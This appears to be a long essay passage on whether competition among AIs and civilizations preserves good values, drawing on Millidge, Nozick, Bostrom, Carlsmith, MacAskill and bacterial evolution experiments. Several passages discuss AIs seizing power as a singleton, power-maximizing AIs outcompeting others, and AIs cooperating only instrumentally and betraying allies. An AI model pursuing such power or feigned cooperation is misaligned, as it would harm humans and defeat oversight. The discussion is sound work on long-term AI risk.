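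The result depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. If one agent is so strong that the other has to keep cooperating, the strong agent can earn 5 every round, and repeating the game won't make fair dealing a better strategy. This is why Millidge lists rough equality of power first among his conditions for the evolution of cooperative values. He expects AIs to meet some of these conditions better than humans do, but has doubts about others.

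| Condition | Why it matters | Would it hold among AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | Doubtful, if gaps in ability become very large |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | Doubtful, if each AI has a single goal and the goals conflict |
| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Probably, since AIs could have better memories and longer lives |
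| Good communication | Agents can negotiate and form large groups | Probably, since AIs could share their internal states directly |
| Cheating is possible | Many human values exist to prevent it | Doubtful, if AIs can read one another's thoughts |
| Limits on computation | Agents need simple rules, such as "do not steal" | Doubtful, if AIs can work out exactly when cheating pays |

If a condition failed, the result would not always be bad. If AIs could read one another's minds, they might cooperate more than humans ever have, although they would then have less use for values such as honesty. Millidge also thinks AIs might merge instead of trading. Joining a larger mind might become more attractive than staying independent, and an open, competitive world could then end up with only one mind. He suggests that such a singleton would have to appeal to the minds that joined it, so its values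 would be less arbitrary than those of an AI that seized power alone.

One commenter on the talk objected that cooperating with others differs from caring about them. An AI that cooperated only because it was useful would betray its allies once it stopped being useful, just as people drop habits that no longer help them. Evolution gave humans friendships that they value for their own sake, but competition among AIs that can plan ahead might produce cooperation without that kind of attachment. Another commenter compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world containing only corporations would be dead. Millidge's theory explains how competition could produce kindness in creatures like humans, but it gives much less reason to expect kindness from minds that can calculate when being kind benefits them.

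### Good values, corrected errors and freedom

These writers make three different claims for competition: that it produces good values, that it corrects bad ones, and that freedom from a single master is good regardless of the outcome. Someone could accept any one and reject the other two.

Bostrom objects to the idea that competition produces good values, arguing that winning doesn't make something good. A plague wouldn't become good by wiping out humanity. This objection works against anyone who defines good values as the ones that survive, but not against Millidge, who already has reasons to value kindness and argues only that it often wins. In the discussion of his talk, someone who appears to be Millidge accepts that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

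The claim that competition corrects bad values requires only that bad values lose, wherever good ones come from. But competition removes bad values only when they make their holders less successful. Slavery survived for thousands of years among rival states, partly because it was profitable for those who practised it. Mill and Popper described a gentler kind of correction, in which people compare ways of life, argue about them and change their minds. That requires variety and free criticism. A singleton could allow both, but it would also have to allow experiments and criticism that threatened its own authority.

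Freedom from a single master may be valuable even if competition does neither of these things. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, people under a benevolent singleton would be unfree if nothing could stop it from changing its policy. In his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the more practical reason that few people would trust anyone else to remake the universe as they pleased, and under a balance of power nobody has to find out what others would do with that much control.

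However, each power in a multipolar world might rule its own territory as a tyrant, and people can't easily leave when the next star is light-years away. Even a peaceful balance among the powers might not help anyone too weak to take part in it. A commenter on Millidge's talk pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other animals is not encouraging. Carlsmith likewise argues that the absence of a dictator "isn't enough". If AIs with no concern for human welfare held nearly all the power, they might bargain fairly with one another and still treat humans badly, because humans would have nothing to offer them. He concludes that agents with good values need some real power, though they don't need to rule.

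A commenter on Carlsmith's essay warns against taking this too far. Ordinary population growth also adds people with different values and reduces everyone's share of power, but few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, because newcomers bring trade and new ideas as well as rivalry. The commenter accepts that this reassurance wouldn't hold if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Popper saw the same danger among humans and called it the paradox of freedom. If freedom has no limits, the strong are free to bully the weak until the weak have no freedom left. His solution was a state that restrains the strong, but independent powers have no such state above them.

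## The case for many powers under a few common limits

Popper argued that the state should restrain the strong so that the weak can stay free. Several writers want a similar arrangement for the long-run future, in which many communities live as they like under a few rules that none of them may break. They object to fixing every value because nobody knows enough to choose them all, and to unlimited competition because the winners could take away everyone else's chance to choose.

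### Nozick's framework for utopias

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this view in the third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell, and doubts that any one community could be ideal for all of them (Essential Scholars, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). He proposes a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities of many kinds, but no community may force its way of life on outsiders. A community can be socialist or very strict if its members agree. Nozick identifies the framework with the minimal state, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else.

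The philosopher Ralf Bader explains the model behind the proposal in *The framework for utopia*. In the model, anyone can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them, and those inhabitants can do the same. People leave a world whenever they can imagine a better one that they believe would last. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants would leave, and Nozick counts a stable world as a utopia for the people in it. Because people want different things, there are many such worlds. In real life, communities take the place of worlds, and people found or join them instead of imagining them.

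The model includes only people's preferences about their own community. If a thousand people want everyone to live as monks and another thousand want everyone to live as merchants, each group can live its own way in its own community, but they can't both get the world they want. Nozick uses the term "imperialists" for people who would use force to spread their way of life, though they can still run their own community on their own principles.

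Nozick also argues that even if one way of life is best for everyone, nobody could design it in advance, any more than cavemen could have planned the best society for all time. Under the framework, communities compete for members and copy what works elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* compares this to Mill's experiments in living and to Hayek's account of markets. It also gives an example of what people's choices among communities can show. About 6% of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live on a kibbutz, a collective settlement, and Nozick took this as a rough measure of how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonable alternative. The figure measures the popularity of kibbutzim rather than the quality of life on them.

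Membership is also poor evidence that a community is good when leaving is hard. Bader notes that people may stay in a community they dislike because the burdens of moving outweigh the benefits. If moving meant a journey of many years between stars, a bad community might keep nearly all its members.

Bader also finds a more serious gap: stability depends only on what the present members want, so a community could achieve it by killing or brainwashing everyone who wished to leave. To rule this out, Nozick needs the theory of individual rights from earlier in his book, although he hoped the argument about utopia would not depend on it. In his model, he forbids the creator of a world to specify what its inhabitants will want, since otherwise anyone could fill a world with people who thought it perfect. The makers of digital minds might be able to specify what those minds want, and a right to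 leave would be useless to minds designed never to want to leave.

### A singleton that does very little

A machine singleton could maintain this framework by enforcing only a few background conditions, such as security. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid and unimaginative and to keep expanding its powers.

He accepts, as Hanson does, that a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it or to inspire its reformers. A good singleton could partly make up for the lack of rivals by deliberately keeping many different societies within its borders. That would limit the damage from one failed society, but it wouldn't help if the singleton itself went bad, because every society would depend on it.

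Nozick's state is supposed to have no right to do more than protect people. Bostrom's machine would be able to do almost anything, and only its goals would keep it from using most of that power.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill applies the same caution to viatopia, his name for a stage on the way to the final future. A society has reached viatopia when it is well placed to achieve a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers look for when they don't know where to go. Aiming for viatopia differs from aiming for a particular ideal society, which he says has a bad record, and from Popper's piecemeal reform, which deals with urgent problems one at a time. He thinks piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when problems conflict, for example when faster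 AI progress would cure diseases sooner but leave less time to prepare for AI's dangers.

A footnote in the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, says that a viatopia must have an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future, so the threshold is 0.5 on the scale used here. A society with a 60% chance of reaching 0.9, and extinction otherwise, has an expected value of 0.54 and qualifies. One with a 70% chance of reaching 0.9 and a 30% chance of a terrible future worth −0.5 has an expected value of 0.48 and does not. Whether a society qualifies also depends on the ethical view used. One certain to become Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia would qualify on a bounded view but fall far short on a linear one.

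The idea is a broader version of the long reflection, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. *What is existential security?* explains that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides humanity's task into three phases. People first make the risk of existential catastrophe low and keep it low, then reflect on what is worth doing, and only then set out to achieve it. Ord suggested centuries or more for the reflection, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one possible viatopia and thinks it might be short, because superintelligent systems could do a lot of thinking quickly. A shorter reflection partly answers Hanson's objection that so long a pause would need very intrusive control, though people would still need time to understand the conclusions and decide whether to accept them.

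MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia would contain includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. He mentions Nozick's framework as another possible viatopia. The definition doesn't require many powers, and a single wise ruler could in principle meet it. In a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argues against relying on such a ruler, because any one ruler probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and the people who win absolute power are often exceptionally cruel. He prefers to spread power widely, so that people with good values can get much of what they want by trading with the rest.

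The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether viatopia was too vague to be useful. MacAskill replied that it rules out some plans, such as building an AI to pursue one favourite moral theory and giving it control of the world. That is true, but the 0.5 threshold is hard to apply, since nobody can tell whether a society has reached it without knowing a good deal about what the best future would be like.

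### Why competition needs limits too

Viatopia requires a society that can steer itself, and Carlsmith explains why unlimited competition might prevent this. He separates two problems. In an arms race, both sides would gain by agreeing to build fewer weapons, so better ways of making agreements could solve that problem. Power-maximizers, which some writers call "locusts", are agents that value growth and control of resources for their own sake, so they would have no reason to agree to grow more slowly. If they also have a competitive advantage over agents with good values, agreements alone won't stop them.

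Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would need substantial restrictions on competition, at least on competition involving power-maximizers. A society might forbid anyone to create them, or limit reproduction, space settlement and military build-up. He finds such controls frightening because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He is also not certain that a world of power-maximizers would be worthless. They would need great intelligence to build starships, and they might be conscious.

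A ban would also need to define who counts as a power-maximizer. Ordinary companies and states can come to value growth for its own sake to some degree, and those that do may grow faster. A rule limited to extreme cases might take effect too late, while a stricter one could apply to almost any ambitious organization.

### Can anyone enforce the limits without ruling?

One objection is that a limit that binds everyone needs a singleton to enforce it. Nozick says his framework might have no central authority. Bader points out that Nozick's argument may show that utopia needs no more than a minimal state, but it leaves open whether people could manage with less. Assadi gives examples of rules that work without a world government. Countries limited their use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the internet directs traffic through shared protocols that no central authority can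 force anyone to follow.

These examples are better models for some limits than for others. The ozone layer can survive a little cheating because the damage depends on total emissions, but a population that copies itself can grow from a single violation. If a thousand powers each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing power-maximizers, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The agreement could still hold if the other powers noticed early and acted together. Assadi suggests that future cryptography might let states prove facts about their forces without revealing military secrets. That would make monitoring easier, but it wouldn't force anyone to act on a violation.

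### Would narrow powers stay narrow?

Even a limited enforcer might not stay limited. In *E pluribus plurum*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2012) rejects Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to the minimal state. He predicts that the state "will never be merely a framework" and will use force to reshape society in its own interests (quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*). Its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus. To protect the right to leave, it would also have to decide how easy leaving should be, and each decision could extend its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Nozick's protective monopoly would have no competitors to restrain it, and that he mentions no constitutional limits.

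The blog replies that Nozick was describing an ideal state, so the conduct of real states doesn't refute him, and that real anarchies have been violent. This defends the ideal but gives little reason to expect an enforcer to remain minimal for millions of years. Bostrom's machine is a better answer, since its designers could leave out any desire to expand. But they would have to get its goals right, and enforcing even a short list of prohibitions can require a lot of surveillance. To stop anyone from secretly creating power-maximizers, the machine might have to inspect every mind and laboratory within its reach.

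Dividing the power to enforce would reduce the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that democracies buy military AI from several suppliers and have several branches of government oversee it, so that no small group can use it to seize power. A world enforcer could be divided the same way, but its parts might then disagree when they needed to act quickly.

### Would temporary rules ever end?

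To prevent permanent power, MacAskill proposes that new laws and institutions expire after a set period unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Because AI could greatly speed up events, the period might be set by the amount of computation done instead of by the calendar.

His best example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under temporary terms, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Members began negotiating permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later. But Intelsat's members were sovereign states. If a world authority controlled every army, nobody outside it could make it step down when its term ended. An expiry date is therefore more credible when several powers remain strong enough to insist on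 it. Designers might instead build the date into the AI systems that enforce the rules. That could work if the systems' goals stayed fixed, but the same technology would make it easy to build a regime that never ended.

Some rules probably shouldn't expire. If a ban on power-maximizers lapsed before people had agreed on a replacement, some could escape into space during even a short gap. MacAskill's list for viatopia has a similar tension, since he wants to keep many futures possible but also wants structures that nobody can easily overturn. He points to the convention that wrote the United States constitution, where about 40 people spent roughly three months agreeing on procedures that left later generations free to experiment and debate. On this model, a few rules would be very hard to change, and they would protect people's freedom to change everything else.

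### Rivals from outside

Common rules would not bind other civilizations. A society that had limited its own growth might meet and lose to one that had not. Carlsmith accepts this but suspects life is so rare that there may be nobody to meet. The objection also applies to a singleton with fixed values, so it gives no reason to prefer a singleton.

A civilization could reduce the risk with rules that restrict what agents aim for, while still building strong defences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Nozick's framework could help peaceful communities discover how to protect themselves jointly from imperialists. However, some of the outsiders might come from Earth, so the rules would have to take effect before settlement. Settlers who left earlier could be impossible to catch, and if defence turned out to be much easier than attack, even nearby colonies could ignore the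 rules once they had established themselves.

### How little common rule is enough?

The position seems to need at least four rules:

- No community may attack or seize another. Nozick makes this the main task of any central authority.
- Nobody may create power-maximizers or let them grow beyond the others' control.
- Nobody may claim unlimited resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so MacAskill warns that one country could come to dominate the others without fighting anyone.
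- There must be an agreed way to change the other rules.

Nozick would add a right to leave. Anyone who thinks one terrible community could outweigh many good ones would also want to ban cruelty to the minds inside each community, including minds made never to complain. Enforcing this ban would require much closer inspection than enforcing the rule against attacking neighbours.

This arrangement could be a singleton or a multipolar future, depending on who could break its rules. Bostrom defines a singleton by its abilities, so an enforcer that could defeat any violator, and could control taxes and territory if it chose, would be one even if it never used most of its power. An alliance whose members reliably acted together could also qualify. Such a singleton would fix a few rules and leave other values open. If a large enough group of powers could defy the rules, the future would still be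 multipolar, and the limits would last only while the strongest powers wanted to keep them.

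## Whether competition keeps diversity or destroys it

If no common rules restrain the strongest powers, competition might leave one kind of agent everywhere, or it might preserve many kinds. Bostrom fears that it would remove nearly everything people value, while Millidge expects variety to survive. Biologists have studied a similar question in laboratories and lakes for about a century. Their results support Millidge fairly well on diversity of form, but they are much weaker evidence about diversity of values.

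### The replicator equation

A standard model of selection is the replicator equation, which tracks the share of a population that belongs to each type. Let xᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness (here, its growth rate) and f̄ the average growth rate of the whole population. Then:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A type's share rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly. The long-run result depends on whether a type's fitness changes as it becomes more common.

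Suppose first that fitness is constant. Type A always grows at 4% a year and type B at 3%, compounded continuously. If A starts as 1% of the population, it reaches half after about 460 years and 99% after about 920. B's share shrinks towards zero, even though its numbers have multiplied about a trillion times by then. If limited food or space keeps the total from growing, B's numbers fall too.

Now suppose that A does worse as it becomes common, perhaps because its members mostly compete with one another. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. Let A's growth rate be 5% minus four percentage points times its share, while B still grows at 3%. When A is rare, it grows at almost 5%, so it spreads. When it makes up 90% of the population, it grows at only 1.4%, so its share falls. The two types settle at half the population each and return to that split after a disturbance.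 Many types can persist in the same way if each type's own numbers are the main limit on its growth.

But frequency dependence doesn't always save the weaker type. If A's growth rate started at 8% instead of 5%, it would still be about 4% when A was almost the whole population, and B would disappear. Two types coexist stably only if each grows faster than the other when rare.

### Gause's test tubes and Hutchinson's plankton

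The competitive exclusion principle applies the constant-fitness case to ecology. If two species depend on the same scarce resource in the same way, and conditions stay constant, one should eventually eliminate the other. The Soviet biologist G. F. Gause tested this in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934) with *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism he grew in tubes of bacteria and yeast. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* summarizes the results. Each of three species reached a stable population when it grew alone. *P. caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, which also fed mainly on floating bacteria. *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

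The winner could also depend on conditions. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. *P. caudatum* therefore had the advantage where using food quickly mattered most, and *P. aurelia* where waste was the main problem.

The ecologist G. E. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, pointed out that lakes seem to break the principle. Many species of floating algae live together in fairly uniform water and compete for the same few nutrients, which are very scarce in summer, so one species should have displaced all the others. Since the principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, Hutchinson concluded that at least one of them must be false for plankton, most likely the assumption that conditions stay constant for long enough. A takeover that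 needs 920 years never finishes if the advantage passes to another species every few months.

Later work found that diversity can survive in steadier conditions. In 1999 Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed in a model that competition for three or more resources can itself keep populations fluctuating, which lets many species live on a few resources. *Structure and Long-Term Stability of the Microbiome in Diverse Diatom Cultures* describes bacteria living with algae that laboratories had kept for years. The kinds of bacteria became more evenly balanced over time, although the researchers had expected most of them to die out in such simple surroundings.

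### Loops and local competition

Exclusion also assumes that competitors can be ranked from best to worst. Carlsmith doubts that any single scale of competitiveness exists. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Results may also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues tested such a loop in 2002 with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain made a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. As in rock, paper, scissors, each strain beat one rival and lost to the other. The toxin-maker killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker because making toxin slows growth.

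The researchers grew this community in three ways for a week, or about 66 generations. On the surface of an undisturbed plate, where bacteria met only their neighbours, all three strains persisted. Each strain's patches advanced into those of a second strain and lost ground to those of the third. In a shaken flask, where every strain met every other, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The same thing happened on plates where the researchers mixed up the patches each day, so the difference came mainly from mixing rather than from whether the food was liquid or solid. The loop therefore preserved diversity only when competition was local.

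Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, found a similar threshold in a model whose individuals can move. With little movement, the three types form spiralling patches and coexist. Above a critical level of movement, the patches outgrow the available space and only one type survives.

Coexistence also depends on the growth medium. In *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, a similar trio coexisted in one medium, but the sensitive strain nearly died out in two others. Coexistence doesn't always require a loop. In simulations from *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, all three strains survived in an expanding colony even when the toxin-maker grew fastest, provided the starting proportions were right. Loops can also break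 down. Kerr's team ended its experiment after a week partly because the sensitive strain had begun to produce its own resistant mutants.

### Lenski's twelve populations

The longest laboratory test of whether diversity lasts began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. In *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, Lenski explains that he chose a single limiting food and a low population density partly to discourage lasting coexistence, which would have complicated his measurements.

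*Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* reports that coexistence still evolved in nine of the twelve populations, each of which split into two lineages that lived together for tens of thousands of generations. In the best-studied pair, one lineage grows faster on glucose and feeds its competitor by releasing acetate as waste. The other eats the acetate and survives better once the glucose is gone. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* reports that in more than 14,000 generations, no third strain appeared that could replace them both.

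The balance between the two lineages shifted over time. A paper abstract on EcoliWiki reports that the glucose specialist could invade both earlier and later generations of its rival, while the rival could invade only earlier generations of the glucose specialist. Each lineage lasted because it kept evolving. Other partnerships ended, including one in the only population that evolved to eat citrate, another ingredient of the liquid. A minority there that couldn't eat citrate survived for over 10,000 generations and then vanished. Lenski's team restarted the population 40 times from frozen samples and never saw the extinction again, so a small laboratory accident may have caused it.

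In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) measured how often the condition for stable coexistence holds. They built strains with one or two of five mutations that had helped Lenski's bacteria early on, then mixed pairs of strains at starting shares of about 1%, 20%, 80% and 99%. Fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs, usually because the faster strain lost some of its advantage as it became common. When fast growers dominate, they use up the glucose sooner, which leaves less time for their advantage to build up.

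In most pairs, however, the better strain kept some advantage at every frequency. In at least two pairs, the advantage switched from one strain to the other as their frequencies changed, as stable coexistence requires. In simulations, frequency dependence usually delayed a takeover by hundreds of generations. It may therefore be nearly universal without preserving most competitors.

Diversity also depends on the number of opportunities in an environment. In *The Repeatability of Adaptive Radiation During Long-Term Experimental Evolution of Escherichia coli*, researchers supplied both glucose and acetate, and all twelve populations diversified within about 330 generations, compared with about 6,500 for the best-studied split in Lenski's experiment. Established competitors can close off these opportunities. *Two modes of evolution shape bacterial strain diversity in the mammalian gut* followed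 *E. coli* that had newly colonized mice. In mice with no resident *E. coli*, the newcomers split into types that lasted for over 6,000 generations, but in mice that already had a resident strain, one successful mutant after another took over the newcomers' population.

### Evolution inside computers

Programs that copy themselves reproduce more like digital minds than bacteria do. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray began with a single program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs soon evolved that had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites spread until hosts became scarce, and then declined. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved, as did programs that exploited them.

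Similarly, in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, one kind of self-copying RNA molecule evolved into three host lineages and two parasitic ones, which eventually reached a fairly stable balance. Few people would count the parasites as an improvement, even though they add to diversity.

Avida, a later system, rewards programs with extra processor time for solving logic problems. Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria found that several specialist types could coexist there if each problem drew on a limited resource, so that its reward fell as more programs solved it. In *Beware batch culture*, which simulated Lenski's daily routine, two lasting types evolved in five of twelve runs, one living on the supplied food and the other on its by-products. In *Trusting the hand that feeds*, which also simulated the routine, 21 of 44 surviving populations showed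 coexistence, though in some it was only temporary.

Endless novelty has been much harder to produce. Tierra yielded a burst of new relationships, but later changes were mostly variations on them. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and colleagues compared several artificial systems with the fossil record, and found that new adaptations kept growing only in the fossils. One possible reason is that designers fix the available problems and resources in advance, so evolution eventually runs out of new ways to survive. A civilization whose technology had stopped advancing might face the same limit, keeping many kinds of agent for a very long time without producing any really new ones.

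### From plankton to values

Millidge uses the plankton as evidence that harsh competition doesn't end in one "uber-organism". He gives several reasons. Extra investment in any one ability brings diminishing returns, and energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialize. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, as the glucose specialist did in Lenski's flasks. When one type becomes dominant, the rest gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties unite against whoever is about to take over.

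The experiments support all of these reasons to some degree. But Millidge accepts that plankton presumably have no values, so his argument still has to show that diversity of forms leads to diversity of values. Natural selection has shaped the thousands of species in a rainforest by one standard, how well they reproduce. Competition among AIs might likewise produce miners, shipbuilders, soldiers, traders and parasites that differ in almost every other way but all care only about growth. Carlsmith allows that a world of power-maximizers could be as varied as an ecosystem, but hardly any of that variety would be in their values.

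The political comparison has the same gap. A coalition against the strongest power helps several powers survive, but it works just as well if they all want the same thing.

A good reply in Millidge's favor is that selection can shape an organism for reproduction without making it want to reproduce. In wolves and humans, a single standard of success has produced many different motives. But Millidge's point about limits on computation applies here too. Animals rely on these motives partly because they can't work out which actions will leave the most offspring, and minds that could work this out might need only one goal.

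Whether different values could coexist therefore depends on how they affect growth. The replicator equation gives different answers in different cases:

| Effect of a value on its holders | What happens to the mix of values |
|---|---|
| None, because holders of all values compete equally well | Only chance changes the shares |
| A fixed cost | Holders lose share until almost none are left |
| An advantage when rare and a disadvantage when common | Several values can persist |
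| Any effect, but the groups never meet or compete | Each group keeps its own mix |

When values don't affect growth, only chance eliminates them, and it works slowly in a large population. Among a trillion independent minds, it would take something like a trillion generations to eliminate every value but one. Among ten powers, a few dozen generations might be enough. Selection is much faster when values do affect growth. If a value reduces its holders' growth by one percentage point a year, they fall from half of the population to about one in 22,000 within a thousand years.

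The third case most resembles the plankton. In a world of traders who break promises whenever they profit from it, a few agents who value honesty for its own sake could charge a high fee for looking after other people's property. As more honest agents appeared, the fee would fall, so both kinds might survive. However, the advantage comes from being a trusted guardian. If an agent that cared only about growth could guarantee its good behaviour in some other way, it could take that role, and nobody would need to value honesty. Frequency dependence therefore protects a value only if agents without that value would find it hard to do the same job.

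### Distance between stars

If one type of colonizer were better everywhere, the distance between colonies would only delay its spread. Colonies light-years apart would compete mostly with their neighbours, like the bacteria on Kerr's undisturbed plate, but local competition saved those bacteria because no strain was best. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in about a million years. Over a billion years, competition across the galaxy might therefore be more like competition in a shaken flask than on a plate.

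Colonies are much more isolated if they can keep newcomers out, or if their galaxies are so far apart that the expansion of the universe ends all contact between them. Such colonies would stop competing with each other, though selection could continue inside each one.

Isolated colonies might also become alike without meeting. Lenski's twelve E. coli populations lived in separate flasks, but helpful mutations often occurred in the same few genes, and most populations split into two lineages. Only one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate in 75,000 generations. If these populations are any guide, colonies under the same pressures would usually arrive at similar solutions and occasionally at a very different one. Colonies that began with different values and faced different local conditions would be more likely to stay different.

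### Near-perfect copying

Selection needs variation, and digital minds could copy themselves far more exactly than living things do. Near-perfect copying would protect each copy's values, but selection could still change how many copies each type of mind had.

The basic replicator equation contains no mutation, so a type whose share reaches zero never returns. Similarly, if minds were copied perfectly, competition could eliminate values, but copying would not create new ones. Diversity could then only stay the same or fall, unless minds changed their values in another way, such as by learning.

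Even very rare copying errors could matter in a large population. If one copy in a billion has altered values and the population makes a trillion copies a year, a thousand altered minds appear each year. Selection would then determine which of them spread. Competition might also favour less careful copying. A lineage that spent years checking every new design could lose unclaimed territory to one that sent its successors out at once, with little concern for their values.

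### A test that could settle the question

Biologists test for stable coexistence by making each type rare in turn and seeing whether it recovers. Researchers could run the same test on values, using a population of capable AI agents that compete for a fixed supply of computing power and copy themselves in proportion to what they earn. Each agent would inherit its final goals separately from its skills and job, so researchers could swap goals between agents in otherwise identical positions. Researchers would then reduce each set of goals in turn to 1% of the population and check whether its share grew.

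If rare goals recovered even after the swaps, competition would be preserving diversity of values directly. If only the jobs recovered, regardless of their holders' goals, the plankton analogy would apply to forms but not to values. If no goals recovered or declined, the mix would depend on starting conditions and luck. The agents would have to be clever enough to understand the competition and plan for it, because simpler ones might keep varied motives for the same reason that animals do. Runs would also have to be long, because a disadvantage of a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to see at first, even though it would eventually decide the outcome.

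A weaker test would be to follow existing industries where some firms pursue a goal besides profit, and check whether those firms keep their market share without subsidies and without giving up the goal.

Another experiment could remove one set of goals completely to see whether it came back. Ascensao, Denk and colleagues ran a similar experiment on bacteria in *Rediversification Following Ecotype Isolation Reveals Hidden Adaptive Potential* (2023). They grew the acetate-eating lineage from Lenski's experiment without its partner. In 2 of 12 cultures, a second type appeared within about 60 generations. It resembled the missing partner in some ways but survived better after the food ran out. Some versions of the new type could invade either original lineage alone, but the one version tested against both together could not. If lost values returned as readily among AIs, losing one would be less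 serious than Yudkowsky fears. But his worry would remain if what returned did the same job without caring about the same things.

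## Whether good values lose ground to power-maximizers

The replicator equation can be used to calculate how fast a value that slows growth disappears, but not to determine which values slow growth. Caring about art or the weak might slow a civilization's growth for as long as the civilization exists, or it might have almost no effect if the civilization grows first and acts on these concerns later. Bostrom's fears for eudaemonic agents are much more serious if the slowdown is permanent.

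### Problems that agreement can solve

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks whether good values would be a handicap in competition because of their content. He separates this question from two other concerns. The first is that machines will outdo biological humans at almost every kind of work, which he expects to happen. Human values could survive this, because humans might direct AIs as parents direct a guard they hire to protect their children. The second is that making AIs reliably do what their owners want may take extra resources, so owners who do this may fall behind. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that engineers have removed this disadvantage.

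Some kinds of competition leave everyone worse off than an available alternative would. Suppose two powers each spend 30% of their output on weapons, though spending 10% each would leave the balance between them unchanged. A treaty would save each of them a fifth of its output, but they may not trust each other to keep it. Among the possible remedies Assadi describes, each side could deposit a large sum that it would lose by cheating, or the two could jointly build machines to enforce the treaty. But one side might hide a flaw in the machines. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked sound but was rigged. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as real warheads, so a state could have got credit for dismantling weapons that it kept.

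Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such problems, because none of the parties wants the waste. But if one of the two powers valued a large arsenal for its own sake, it would lose by signing the treaty. The other power, which has the better values, would then have to keep spending 30% or risk defeat, and no bargain would remove that disadvantage.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined the idea that agents with good values have no such disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals. The name comes from a proof about some symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow it too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

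The usual example outside mathematics is a contest between a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness and an AI that wants to maximize paperclips. Both need resources, security and allies, so their best moves are the same for most of the contest. They differ only at the end, when they use what they have gained to make happy lives or paperclips. Shulman made a similar argument in 2012 about civilizations that settle space at full speed and turn to welfare afterwards. However, the assumption implies only that each side can expect to keep its starting share, so a utilitarian who starts with 1% of the world's resources should expect to finish with about 1%.

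*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) reconstructs and criticizes an earlier, more hopeful argument by Christiano. Christiano argued that selection would favour patience among minds that can plan ahead and design their successors, unlike animals, which mostly act on short-sighted drives and can't choose their offspring's values. The most influential people in a thousand years would be the heirs of those who cared most about what would happen that far ahead. Christiano expected many of their values to be fairly close to his own.

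Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that planning could save some altruism but expects altruism to remain a minority value. Companies and governments plan too, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has good reason to be patient. Patience therefore favours altruists only if they have more of it than their rivals. Tomasik also thinks competition would preserve cooperation among the powerful more reliably than it would preserve compassion for minds with nothing to offer.

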